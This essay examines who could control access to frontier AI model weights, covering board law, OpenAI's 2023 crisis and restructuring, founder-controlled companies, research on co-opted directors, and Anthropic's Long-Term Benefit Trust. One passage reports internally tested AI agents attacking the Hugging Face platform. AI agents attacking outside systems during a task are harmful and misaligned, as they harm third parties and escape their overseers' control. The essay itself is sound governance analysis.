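OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all Delaware companies. Under Delaware law, the board directs a company's business, and managers have only the authority the board gives them. An employee who refuses the chief executive's request for weights is disobeying a superior, but the chief executive has to accept a refusal from the board.

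Directors owe the company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which forbids them from putting their own interests first. Each director may inspect the company's books and records for purposes connected with the role. Companies usually cover directors' legal costs and buy insurance against claims, so a director who delays a profitable project in good faith is unlikely to pay for it personally.

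Directors owe these duties to the company and its stockholders, however, not to outsiders whom a misused model could harm. Delaware courts give directors wide latitude, and a director could defend refusing a request by arguing that misuse would lead to lawsuits and lost customers. That defence is weaker when granting the request would probably be very profitable and any harm would fall on other people.

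Directors also act together, by majority vote. One director normally has no veto, so the majority could instruct a dissenting director to approve a request. A company that wanted individual refusals to count would have to write that rule into its charter or a contract.

Directors' right to inspect records is of little use if they don't know that there is anything to look for. Large companies' boards typically meet fewer than ten times a year, most outside directors have other jobs, and management prepares the board papers. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until 2023, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

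### What a public benefit corporation changes

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, companies with a public purpose written into their charters. The board of such a company must balance stockholders' interests against that purpose and the interests of people the company affects (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

The main benefit of a public benefit corporation for a director with a key share is legal protection. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel in 2024, told Time that stockholders would find it harder to sue a board for putting safety ahead of profit. But he knew of no way for the public to sue a board that neglected its purpose, and he called the legal form "a flexibility, not a mandate". A director can therefore refuse a dangerous request with less legal risk than at an ordinary company, but faces little additional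 risk for approving every request.

### Five days at OpenAI

The fullest test of an AI company's board came in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. On paper, they were freer than the directors of a public benefit corporation. They governed the non-profit that controlled the business, and they had no duty to increase its investors' profits.

Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors were Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora.

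On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair of the board. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no example. Brockman resigned from the company the same day. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, then replaced her on Sunday with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch.

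Microsoft, which was OpenAI's main investor, and several venture capital firms pressed for Altman's return. Investors had valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion, and many employees expected to sell equity soon at about that valuation. Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman jobs running a new AI laboratory. On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to follow them there unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever. Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

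Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers also joined. Altman regained his board seat the following March. OpenAI also appointed three new directors that month, NTD reported.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board and attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety. According to OpenAI's summary, the review found that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without warning the company's main partners or letting Altman answer their complaints. OpenAI published only the summary, and the directors who commissioned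 the review had taken office through the settlement that brought Altman back.

In *The Economist* in 2024, Toner and McCauley argued from their experience that self-regulation by AI companies would prove unenforceable under the pressure of huge potential profits. The board's handling of Altman's dismissal may also have contributed to its failure, since the board might have kept more support if it had prepared its case and warned Microsoft. A single episode cannot show how much the handling mattered. But no court or stockholder vote overturned the dismissal. The board had the legal power to remove Altman but could not make the decision last, because the staff could leave and Microsoft was ready to employ them.

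### What a key share would have changed

Even if each of the four directors had held a key share, and nobody could have copied or retrained OpenAI's strongest models without their approval, that probably wouldn't have kept Altman out. His supporters weren't asking for access to the weights, and locking the models wouldn't have persuaded researchers to stay.

The key shares could have protected the weights during the confusion. OpenAI had three chief executives within five days, and most of its staff were threatening to join another company. There is no public evidence that anyone tried to take a model with them, but a company is unlikely to watch its ordinary security procedures closely in such a week. The protection would still have had a large gap, because directors could not have locked any usable copy that Microsoft already held. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and ran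 OpenAI's models on its own cloud, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said during the crisis that Microsoft could carry on the work if OpenAI disappeared.

The directors might also have refused to hand over their shares until they got better terms in the negotiations. That would have strengthened their position, but a keyholder's job is to judge requests for access, and using a share to protect one's own seat would abuse that role. If the shares had been tied to board seats, three of the four would have passed within days to people acceptable to Altman's supporters, so control of a scheme that relied only on directors would have changed along with the board.

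Key shares might have helped more before the dismissal. Directors who distrusted a chief executive could refuse one request and ask for evidence, which is a much smaller step than dismissal and less likely to provoke a revolt. But the 2023 quarrel was about candour, and the directors may not have had a request they could refuse.

### The OpenAI Foundation and its undertakings

The crisis set off an effort to restructure the company, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. When OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation owns 26% of the company, Microsoft owns roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors own the rest. The Foundation also has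 special shares that let it alone appoint the company's directors and replace them at any time, so neither Altman nor the investors can vote them out.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for commitments from the company. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's charter must require directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, in safety and security matters. For a director with a key share, this is stricter than the ordinary rules for a public benefit corporation, which require a board to balance profit against purpose.

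Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, regards this as the most important concession the attorneys general won. It also points out that OpenAI has not publicly said what counts as a safety and security decision. Exporting a copy of the weights would presumably count, but OpenAI might treat retraining a model for a large customer as ordinary business.

The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or any reduction in its right to appoint directors. The Attorney General can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a similar promise to give Delaware advance notice of significant governance changes. A company could promise the same notice before altering a quorum or replacing a keyholder. Notice is weaker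 than a veto, but it would prevent the company's leaders from doing either quietly.

The weakest part of the arrangement is the overlap between the two boards. In mid-2026, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, were also directors of the company they supervised. OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid fragmented governance. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that directors with seats on both boards would find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The memorandum requires yearly training for these directors on their separate duties, and the company's own chief compliance officer helps to provide it.

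Both states also obtained a promise that, within a year, a second director would serve on the Foundation's board but not the company's. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced two new directors, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, but each joined both boards. Not For Private Gain noted that both men run companies that OpenAI features on its website as customers. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment research at OpenAI, to its board. He sits on the company's board only as a non-voting observer, so his appointment appears to fulfil the promise a few weeks before the deadline.

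Christiano is a critic of AI companies, including OpenAI, and wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that they were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. If OpenAI gave key shares to directors, Christiano and Zico Kolter, the two Foundation directors with no seat on the company's board, would be the strongest candidates because neither owes a duty to the company's stockholders. However, they still serve alongside Altman, and most of the other Foundation directors also help run the company.

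### The Safety and Security Committee

The closest thing OpenAI has to a group of keyholders is the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations, and Altman was one of the four directors leading it (OpenAI, 2024). He left the committee that September, when, according to Fortune (2024), it gained the power to delay launches until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. Fortune (2025) described it as a panel of four that could halt a release it considered unsafe.

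The California memorandum preserves that power and extends it to models that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it to release. It also provides for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives all the information the board regularly gets and anything else it gets on AI safety. He is therefore as well informed as the company's directors, but they depend on what management tells them.

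Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter has since provided some evidence in his testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, which Not For Private Gain quotes. He said that the committee had formally requested delays to two models, that its requests for more information had held up others, and that nobody had resisted when it used its authority. This could mean that management accepts the committee's decisions, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything very costly. The quoted testimony doesn't identify the models or give dates.

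The committee is not publicly known to have stopped a release in 2026. OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, a model it judged capable of finding and exploiting unknown security flaws without human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the delays as the company's own decisions and does not mention the committee, though the committee may have been involved privately.

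A power over releases would have done little about that summer's most serious incident, in which about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have their own staff for this work.

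The committee's agreed remit covers model development as well as release, so it may have the authority to intervene in internal testing. Authority over internal use matters more than authority over launches when deciding who should hold key shares, because leaders who wanted to misuse a model could do so without releasing it. But part-time directors can intervene only in work they know about.

A key share would let directors block access by doing nothing. Under OpenAI's safety policy, as Stokel-Walker describes it, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee can intervene. Even when the committee objects, it depends on employees to carry out its decision. If its members held key shares for internal access, a request they never saw would fail, so management would have to come to them with an explanation. The explanation might be misleading,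 but the directors would at least know that somebody wanted access.

### Companies whose founder can replace the board

Altman could not vote out the directors who dismissed him, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chair and chief executive, could vote out Meta's directors. His special shares carry ten votes each and give him a majority of Meta's votes, although he owns a much smaller part of the company. Elon Musk has similar control of xAI through SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026. He is SpaceX's chief executive and has most of its votes.

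Directors of these companies have the same formal authority as directors elsewhere, and they owe duties to the whole company, including its other stockholders. They can refuse a request, resign in public or leave other investors to sue. But they cannot credibly threaten to dismiss a founder who can elect their successors. Replacing a director takes some time and may attract attention, so a director's key share might stop a founder acting on impulse. But a patient founder could fill the board with more agreeable people long before asking for the weights.

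Public benefit status does little to change this, since a founder with enough votes may also be able to end it. xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023 and gave up that status in 2024.

Anthropic's founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general matters when the company went public in November 2026, but a separate trust has the power to appoint most of its directors. Meta and SpaceX have no such body, so shares of the key could bind each company's founder only if enough of them belonged to people whom a stockholder vote could not replace.

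## How independent are outside directors whom the chief executive helped choose?

Most chief executives lack a founder's voting power, but they can still influence who joins the board, because stockholders almost always elect the company's nominees. An outside director with a key share might therefore owe the seat partly to the chief executive the share is meant to restrain. Economists' studies have mostly found signs that directors are more lenient with a chief executive who helped choose them, but economists have had more trouble showing that the way the directors were chosen is the cause.

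### How success buys a softer board

*Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) models how a chief executive gains influence over board appointments without anyone breaking a rule. In the model, directors estimate their chief executive's ability from the company's results. They dismiss the chief executive if the estimate falls below what they could expect from a replacement. If the estimate is well above that, the chief executive is hard to replace and can bargain with the board over pay and who fills its vacancies.

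Suppose the directors believe that their chief executive earns the company $50 million a year more than any likely successor would. They would rather accept a new director they have doubts about than risk losing that money. A chief executive they rate no higher than a successor lacks this bargaining power. One who has it will usually ask for directors who dislike monitoring, since close monitoring might turn up a reason for dismissal. Once those directors join, the board looks less hard for bad news and is slower to act on it.

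The model also explains how some boards stay effective even though chief executives help choose their members. Poor results lower the estimate of the chief executive's ability and reduce their bargaining power, so the next vacancies go to directors who are more independent. In a survey of the research, *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, Hermalin and Weisbach (2003) concluded that boards appear to change with the chief executive's bargaining power.

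This pattern is a concern for key shares because directors would be least independent at the AI company doing best, which may well be the one with the most capable models.

### Who puts names forward

A chief executive can influence the choice of directors most directly by sitting on the committee that nominates them. Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, studied American companies in the mid-1990s. They counted a chief executive as involved if he or she sat on the nominating committee or if the company didn't have one. Companies with involved chief executives appointed fewer independent directors and more "gray outsiders", people who don't work for the company but have a conflict of interest, such as a business relationship with it. When these companies did appoint an independent director, their stock price reacted less favourably than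 at other companies. Those directors were also more likely to sit on many other boards, which leaves less time for each.

This evidence doesn't separate the effect of a chief executive helping to choose directors from the effect of the chief executive's power in general. A chief executive powerful enough to sit on the nominating committee might have ended up with a pliable board anyway. Stock prices also reflect what investors expected of a director rather than what the director did.

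Chief executives have since lost their formal role in choosing directors. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, American stock exchanges adopted rules requiring independent nominating committees. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) reports that the share of large companies whose chief executive was involved in choosing directors, by Shivdasani and Yermack's measure, fell from about 54% in 1998 to 1.9% in 2010.

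Informal influence is harder to trace. Since 2003 American regulators have required companies to disclose who recommended each new independent director, but *Searching For Directors* (Ferri, Ou and Wang, 2023) found the information missing for 74% of them. Where companies did disclose it, search firms had recommended 44%, sitting independent directors 30%, and the chief executive or other executives 20%. The true share for executives could be much higher, since companies have little reason to disclose it. *Director Appointments* (Cai, Nguyen and Walkling) examined 9,923 appointments between 2003 and 2014, and found that people with professional ties to the existing board made up 13% of potential candidates but 69% of those appointed.

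### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

Coles and colleagues used dates to make up for the missing information. They called a director "co-opted" if he or she joined the board after the chief executive took office, and measured the co-opted share of each board. Their data cover companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American listed companies that excludes the smallest, from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69% of directors were formally independent, but 47% were co-opted. As a chief executive's tenure lengthens, the co-opted share keeps rising while the formally independent share barely changes.

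Boards are usually more likely to dismiss a chief executive after poor stock returns. Coles and colleagues found that this link weakened as co-option, the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office, increased. It was almost two-thirds weaker when co-option was one standard deviation above the average, which is about three more seats on a board of ten, and it nearly disappeared on a fully co-opted board. The same increase in co-option was associated with 7% higher pay for the chief executive, about $345,000 a year, and 3% more capital spending. The proportion of formally independent directors explained little about dismissals or pay. But where independent directors who joined before the chief executive held more seats, dismissals followed performance more closely and pay was lower, which suggests that they did monitor the chief executive.

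The dismissal figures are rough. Companies seldom admit to firing anyone, so Coles and colleagues treated every departure before age 60 as forced.

"Co-opted Boards" tries to isolate the effect of co-option in two ways. The first compares each company with itself over time, which removes any fixed differences between companies. The second uses a rule that the stock exchanges proposed in 2002, which required a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short mostly complied by adding directors, who were by definition co-opted because they joined under the current chief executive. A reform intended to make boards more independent therefore also made them more co-opted. In this second test, the effect on pay held up well, the effect on dismissals only just did, and the effect on investment was too uncertain to count. The test assumes that the other reforms of 2002 affected these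 companies no more than the rest. That is debatable, because companies with weak boards may have felt more pressure from all of the reforms.

At a company whose founder has always been chief executive, such as Meta, every outside director is co-opted by this definition. At OpenAI in 2023, by contrast, two of the three outside directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, had joined the board in 2018, the year before he became chief executive. The third, Helen Toner, joined in 2021, so arriving after the chief executive doesn't always make a director loyal.

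### Friends, former colleagues and friendly analysts

Directors who count as independent under exchange rules may also have social ties to the chief executive. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, studied America's hundred largest companies from 1996 to 2005. They counted a director as socially tied to the chief executive if the two shared at least two things from a list: military service, a university at around the same time, a home region, an academic subject, an industry, or a mutual connection on the board. By the usual definition, 87% of boards had an independent majority. When Hwang and Kim reclassified socially tied directors as not independent, the share fell to 62%.

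Cardinal Health, a drug distributor, had 13 directors in 2000, ten of them formally independent. Only five of those ten had no social ties to the chief executive. One of the other five came from the chief executive's home town, had attended the same university and had given the chief executive's son a job.

Hwang and Kim found that boards with a formally independent majority paid chief executives about the same as other boards. Boards whose majority also had no social ties to the chief executive paid $3.3 million a year less, against an average of $12.8 million. The ties may not have caused the difference, since no outside event determined who had them, and complicated companies may need both a friendlier board and a more expensive chief executive. Hwang and Kim reply that worse operating results followed the extra pay, which would be surprising if it were buying talent. IEDP's *Corporate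 Governance and the Old Boys' Network*, a summary of research by a Dr Nguyen, reports that well-connected chief executives were about a third as likely as others to be fired for equally poor results.

Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, had a better way to separate cause from coincidence. They followed 2,083 companies from the S&P 1500 between 2000 and 2007 and recorded whether each director and chief executive had worked together elsewhere, studied at the same institution or belonged to the same club or charity. Powerful chief executives were more likely to get new directors with such ties. The study then looked at directors who died or retired, because those departures are usually unrelated to the company's recent performance. Company value rose when a tied director left, and by significantly more than when an untied one did. Directors may choose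 when to retire, so retirement is less random than death, but it isn't obvious why that would matter more for tied directors.

They also examined takeovers, which the chief executive often initiates and the board must approve. Companies whose directors had many ties to the chief executive made more takeovers, and their average bid cost their stockholders $473 million, $354 million more than at other companies. The harm was concentrated where stockholders had weak rights, so other checks seem able to make up for a friendly board.

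However, *Social Networks, Risk Taking, and Firm Value* (Lee, 2012) found that American companies with more ties between the chief executive and the board made fewer acquisitions between 2000 and 2010. The two studies cover much the same years, so the result probably depends on how each defines a tie. Cai and colleagues add that investors reacted worse to new directors with connections to the chief executive, while shared schooling and social ties had little effect. Working relationships may therefore be a better warning sign than having attended the same university.

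Companies can also pick people who already agree with management. *Hiring Cheerleaders* (Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, 2012) studied stock analysts who later joined the boards of companies they had covered. Of these analysts' recommendations, 82.0% had been "buy" or "strong buy", compared with 56.9% for all other analysts. They were also worse analysts than their peers. This is unusually clean evidence about selection because the analysts gave their opinions before they were appointed, so they were not flattering someone who had already given them a seat, although some may have been hoping for one. The companies later performed poorly and engaged in more earnings management. Those outcomes are harder to attribute to one new director, since a company that hires an admirer may already be in trouble.

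### The case for friendly directors

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira argued in 2007 that stockholders can be better off with a friendly board. Directors both advise and monitor the chief executive, and they rely on the chief executive for information to do either. Fuller information improves their advice but also helps them to interfere. A chief executive who faces strict directors will therefore tell them less, and the company may lose more from worse advice than it gains from closer monitoring. Takeover results partly fit this idea. Social ties on the board have been associated with better stock market reactions to a bid when the company most needed advice, and with worse reactions when it most needed monitoring.

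In 2010, Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas examined whether the effect of outside directors depends on how hard a company is for outsiders to understand. They used the same wave of American reforms, which forced some companies to add outside directors, and measured difficulty by how many analysts followed each company and how accurate their forecasts were. Adding outsiders improved performance at companies that were easy to understand and damaged it at companies that were hard to understand. An AI developer is surely among the harder ones. Coles and colleagues also mention preliminary results in which co-option was associated with higher company value where research spending and specialised skills mattered most.

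These are serious objections to filling a board with strangers. Secrecy is less of a problem with keyholders, because a chief executive who tells them nothing gets no approval. But a keyholder who doesn't know the business would be less likely to notice a false explanation.

Forcing companies to make their boards more independent has had mixed effects. British boards that brought in outsiders to meet the Cadbury code of 1992 became more likely to recruit their next chief executive from outside, and investors welcomed those appointments. In America, chief executives seem partly to have found other allies. Fracassi and Tate found that the share of directors with ties to the chief executive did not fall significantly after the reforms. Kim (2009), in *Three Essays on Corporate Boards*, found that some audit committees swapped members with financial or family ties for members with social ties,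 and that these companies then manipulated their earnings more than others did. Kim and Lu (2016), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, report that chief executives whose boards had to become more independent grew closer to their fellow executives, partly by appointing people they already knew. This did not happen where the chief executive had gained social ties to the independent directors. At an AI company, these fellow executives would write the requests that keyholders read.

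### Tesla's pay case and Delaware's new test

Courts have had to decide how much such ties matter. In 2018 Tesla's board awarded Elon Musk stock options worth up to $55.8 billion if the company met a series of targets, and the other stockholders approved the plan by a large majority of votes. A stockholder, Richard Tornetta, sued, and in January 2024 Kathaleen McCormick, the chief judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, cancelled the award. She held that Musk had controlled the negotiations over his pay although he owned only about 22% of the company.

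Tesla told stockholders that the directors who negotiated with Musk were independent, but McCormick looked at their circumstances. Antonio Gracias had been in business with Musk for many years and took holidays with his family. Robyn Denholm had no such friendship, but most of her wealth came from her pay as a Tesla director, which she described as life-changing. Tesla's general counsel, who worked on the plan for the company, had once been Musk's divorce lawyer.

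Stockholders voted for the award again in June 2024, and McCormick again refused to allow it. The Delaware Supreme Court restored it in December 2025, reasoning that cancellation would leave Musk unpaid for six years of work, and gave Tornetta one dollar in nominal damages. The justices disagreed about whether McCormick was right about the directors' conduct and decided the appeal only on the remedy. They therefore did not overturn her account of how formally independent directors can depend on a chief executive.

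By then Delaware's legislature had made such findings less likely. A March 2025 law requires courts to presume that a listed company's director is disinterested in any deal to which the director is not a party, if the board has decided that the director meets the stock exchange's independence criteria. A stockholder can overcome that presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship. Being nominated by someone with an interest in the deal is not, by itself, evidence against a director. The law also requires a stockholder who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to elect most of the board to hold at least a third of the votes to count as controlling. Musk's 22% would not have been enough, but the law did not apply to his case because Tornetta had sued years earlier.

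Supporters of the law wanted predictability. Several companies, including Tesla, had left Delaware or threatened to, and a board can check an exchange's list of criteria more easily than it can predict how a judge will view a holiday. The clause on nomination is also defensible, because co-option describes an average tendency, and a court that treated it as proof of dependence would disqualify nearly half of all directors. Still, Coles and colleagues found the date and manner of appointment most informative and exchange independence least informative. The law governs lawsuits over deals, not requests for model weights, so a company can still set a stricter test for its keyholders.

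### From pay and dismissals to requests for access

Researchers studied pay, dismissals and acquisitions because companies report them, and none of these studies observed a director refusing a dangerous request. A director who overpays a chief executive loses almost nothing personally, whereas one who helped to release a dangerous model might have to live with the consequences, so even a friend of the chief executive could refuse. But the danger in a request for access may be apparent only to someone who doubts the stated reason, whereas everyone can see poor stock returns. Sympathy for the chief executive could therefore affect keyholders' decisions more than it affects decisions about pay. Acquisitions are the closest parallel, because management proposes them and the board must consent, but the findings on acquisitions conflict.

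Coles and colleagues point out that independent directors who predate the chief executive may have little influence, because boards decide by majority. A higher quorum would give them more. An average board of ten has about three such directors, and if access to the weights required eight approvals, those three could block it together. But they would not stay long. Liu (2010) found in *The Role of Networks in the CEO and Director Labor Market* that new chief executives reshape their boards in their first years, and that directors with connections to them tend to replace departing directors who have none.

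A chief executive may not need to change who is on the board if he or she can influence which directors sit on its committees. Kim found that at America's largest companies, directors with financial or family ties filled 21% of audit committee seats when the chief executive helped to assign members, and 8% when he or she did not. Requiring only a quorum of keyholders creates a similar risk. Under a 4-of-7 rule, a chief executive who can decide which keyholders to approach needs only four sympathetic ones, and the other three may never learn of the request.

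## Mission trusts as keyholders: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

A company could also look for keyholders outside the boardroom, among people whom neither stockholders nor managers elect. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are such a group. They own no stock in the company, choose their own successors, and can appoint most of the company's directors. They do not hold key shares, so the question is how well their position would suit them to the job.

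### A trust with a purpose instead of beneficiaries

In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for particular people, who can sue them if they neglect it. A purpose trust has no such beneficiaries, and its trustees must use the property to pursue a stated aim. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust whose aim is the company's own: the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees must ensure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects.

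Suppose Anthropic's leaders asked to retrain a model without its safeguards for a customer offering a billion dollars. A director who owned stock would probably gain from saying yes. A trustee would gain no money from either answer, and could defend a refusal by pointing to the trust's purpose. But how carefully the trustee examined the request would depend on conscience, reputation and available time, because having no money at stake isn't itself a reason to be careful.

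### How the trustees get their power

Anthropic's founders wrote an early version of the Long-Term Benefit Trust into their first investment agreements in 2021. In 2023 they established it as a trust and gave it a special class of stock, Class T, whose only real use is to elect and remove directors. The trustees could elect one of the five directors at first, then two, then three. Anthropic promised they would elect a majority within four years.

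The Trust has five seats, and trustees serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. The trustees have filled vacancies since then, but they must seek and consider the views of the chief executive and the directors on each appointment. Anthropic says trustees are paid only for their time and service and have no share in its profits.

Of the first five trustees, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remains. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 for a job in the American government and has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. The current trustees include Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January. Ben Bernanke,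 who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined later in 2026. His arrival brought the number of trustees to four, leaving one seat empty.

Anthropic must give the Trust advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business, such as a merger. The notice lets the trustees object before a decision takes effect, but they can't veto it. Copying or retraining a model is much less likely to require notice, since Anthropic's staff routinely do both.

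The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive either. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed this to TheWrap in 2023 for *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and said it would remain true after the Trust had appointed most of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no such power in the 2026 prospectus. The trustees would have to work through the directors, who can dismiss a chief executive. If the directors they had appointed refused to act, the trustees could replace them with others who might.

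### Who votes after the stock market listing

Anthropic's stock began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. The company set out its voting rules in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed with American regulators before the sale. There are five classes of stock:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other stockholders | One per share | Yes |
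| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company the co-founders own | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The seven co-founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, jointly control the founders' 50.1%. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority normally decides. If they can't agree, the share's votes generally divide in proportion to the Class A stockholders' votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus.

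The founders' control can also end. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that a transition begins if the Founder LLC has fewer than three founders for 90 consecutive days. After another 450 days, Anthropic takes back the Class F and Class E shares without payment. The Trust keeps its right to appoint directors, and ordinary stockholders decide everything else.

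The board's safety and risk committee would be a natural place to look for directors to hold key shares. In October 2026, *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, named its members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, was the lead independent director. Narasimhan has experience of weighing safety against sales, but he also has a large company to run, and a two-person committee can't easily cover for an absent member.

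Because the Trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the audit and pay committees still consist entirely of independent directors. Anthropic uses the exemption to seat Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors. She is Anthropic's president, its board chair and the chief executive's sister. Shivdasani and Yermack's measure of influence over nominations would not count her, because it covers only chief executives. The trustees' power to choose most directors limits the influence this seat gives her, provided they find their own candidates rather than accept the committee's.

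### Who can overrule the trustees

In 2023, the Trust's lawyers described three ways to change its powers. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board. Without that limit, trustees could install friendly directors and then rewrite the rules with them. A large enough majority of stockholders could also make changes without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a failsafe and designed the required majority to rise as the Trust's power grew.

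The exact majority is hard to determine from secondary accounts. Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, an automated summary of the charter in force before the listing, gives it as 85% of the voting power from November 2025, with an alternative that needed 75% of the voting stock held by founders. Neither figure is safe to rely on now, because such a summary is weak evidence and the listing introduced new classes of stock.

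*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing's most relevant parts, concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. That would help explain why Anthropic gives employees Class E stock, which has no financial value and carries votes on only a few matters. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic as long as they hold the Class F share, and the Trust to run it once enough of them have left.

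In November 2023, OpenAI's chief executive and nearly all of his staff defeated the board by threatening to leave. At Anthropic, leadership and staff could apparently defeat the trustees through a formal vote. The founders would still need the support of enough employees, so they couldn't remove the trustees on their own. But the trustees would be weakest in a dispute where the staff sided with leadership.

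There is a reasonable argument for letting somebody overrule the trustees. Five people with no stake in a company could misjudge its mission or pursue their own causes, and a body that chooses its own members might never correct the mistake. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it left the brand's social mission to an independent board whose members it couldn't easily remove. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and seven American states sold pension fund holdings in Unilever worth almost $1 billion. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Fortune (2026) that the independent board was "an ill-considered arrangement".

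Unilever got round the independent board in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local company, because it didn't need anything from the board to complete the sale. Trustees with key shares would be harder to bypass, which makes Fried's objection more serious for them. If all five trustees became unreasonable, nobody could retrain a model lawfully until someone replaced them. An override is therefore sensible, but it should be slow enough that leaders can't use it to win a dispute over a single request.

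### Critics, and what Anthropic has answered

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could act against stockholders' wishes. The company hadn't published the details of the Trust, and its public statements did not make clear how easily stockholders could overrule or abolish it. Giving the Trust a key share would not answer this criticism if stockholders could take the share away.

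Anthropic described the Trust from the start as an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others. It argued that few people get such a structure right the first time, so there had to be a way to correct mistakes, and that checks on a company matter more as its technology grows more powerful. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic also committed to consult the trustees about changes to the policy and to send them its assessments of a model's dangers before releasing it. The registration statement made the voting structure public three years after the Trust was set up.

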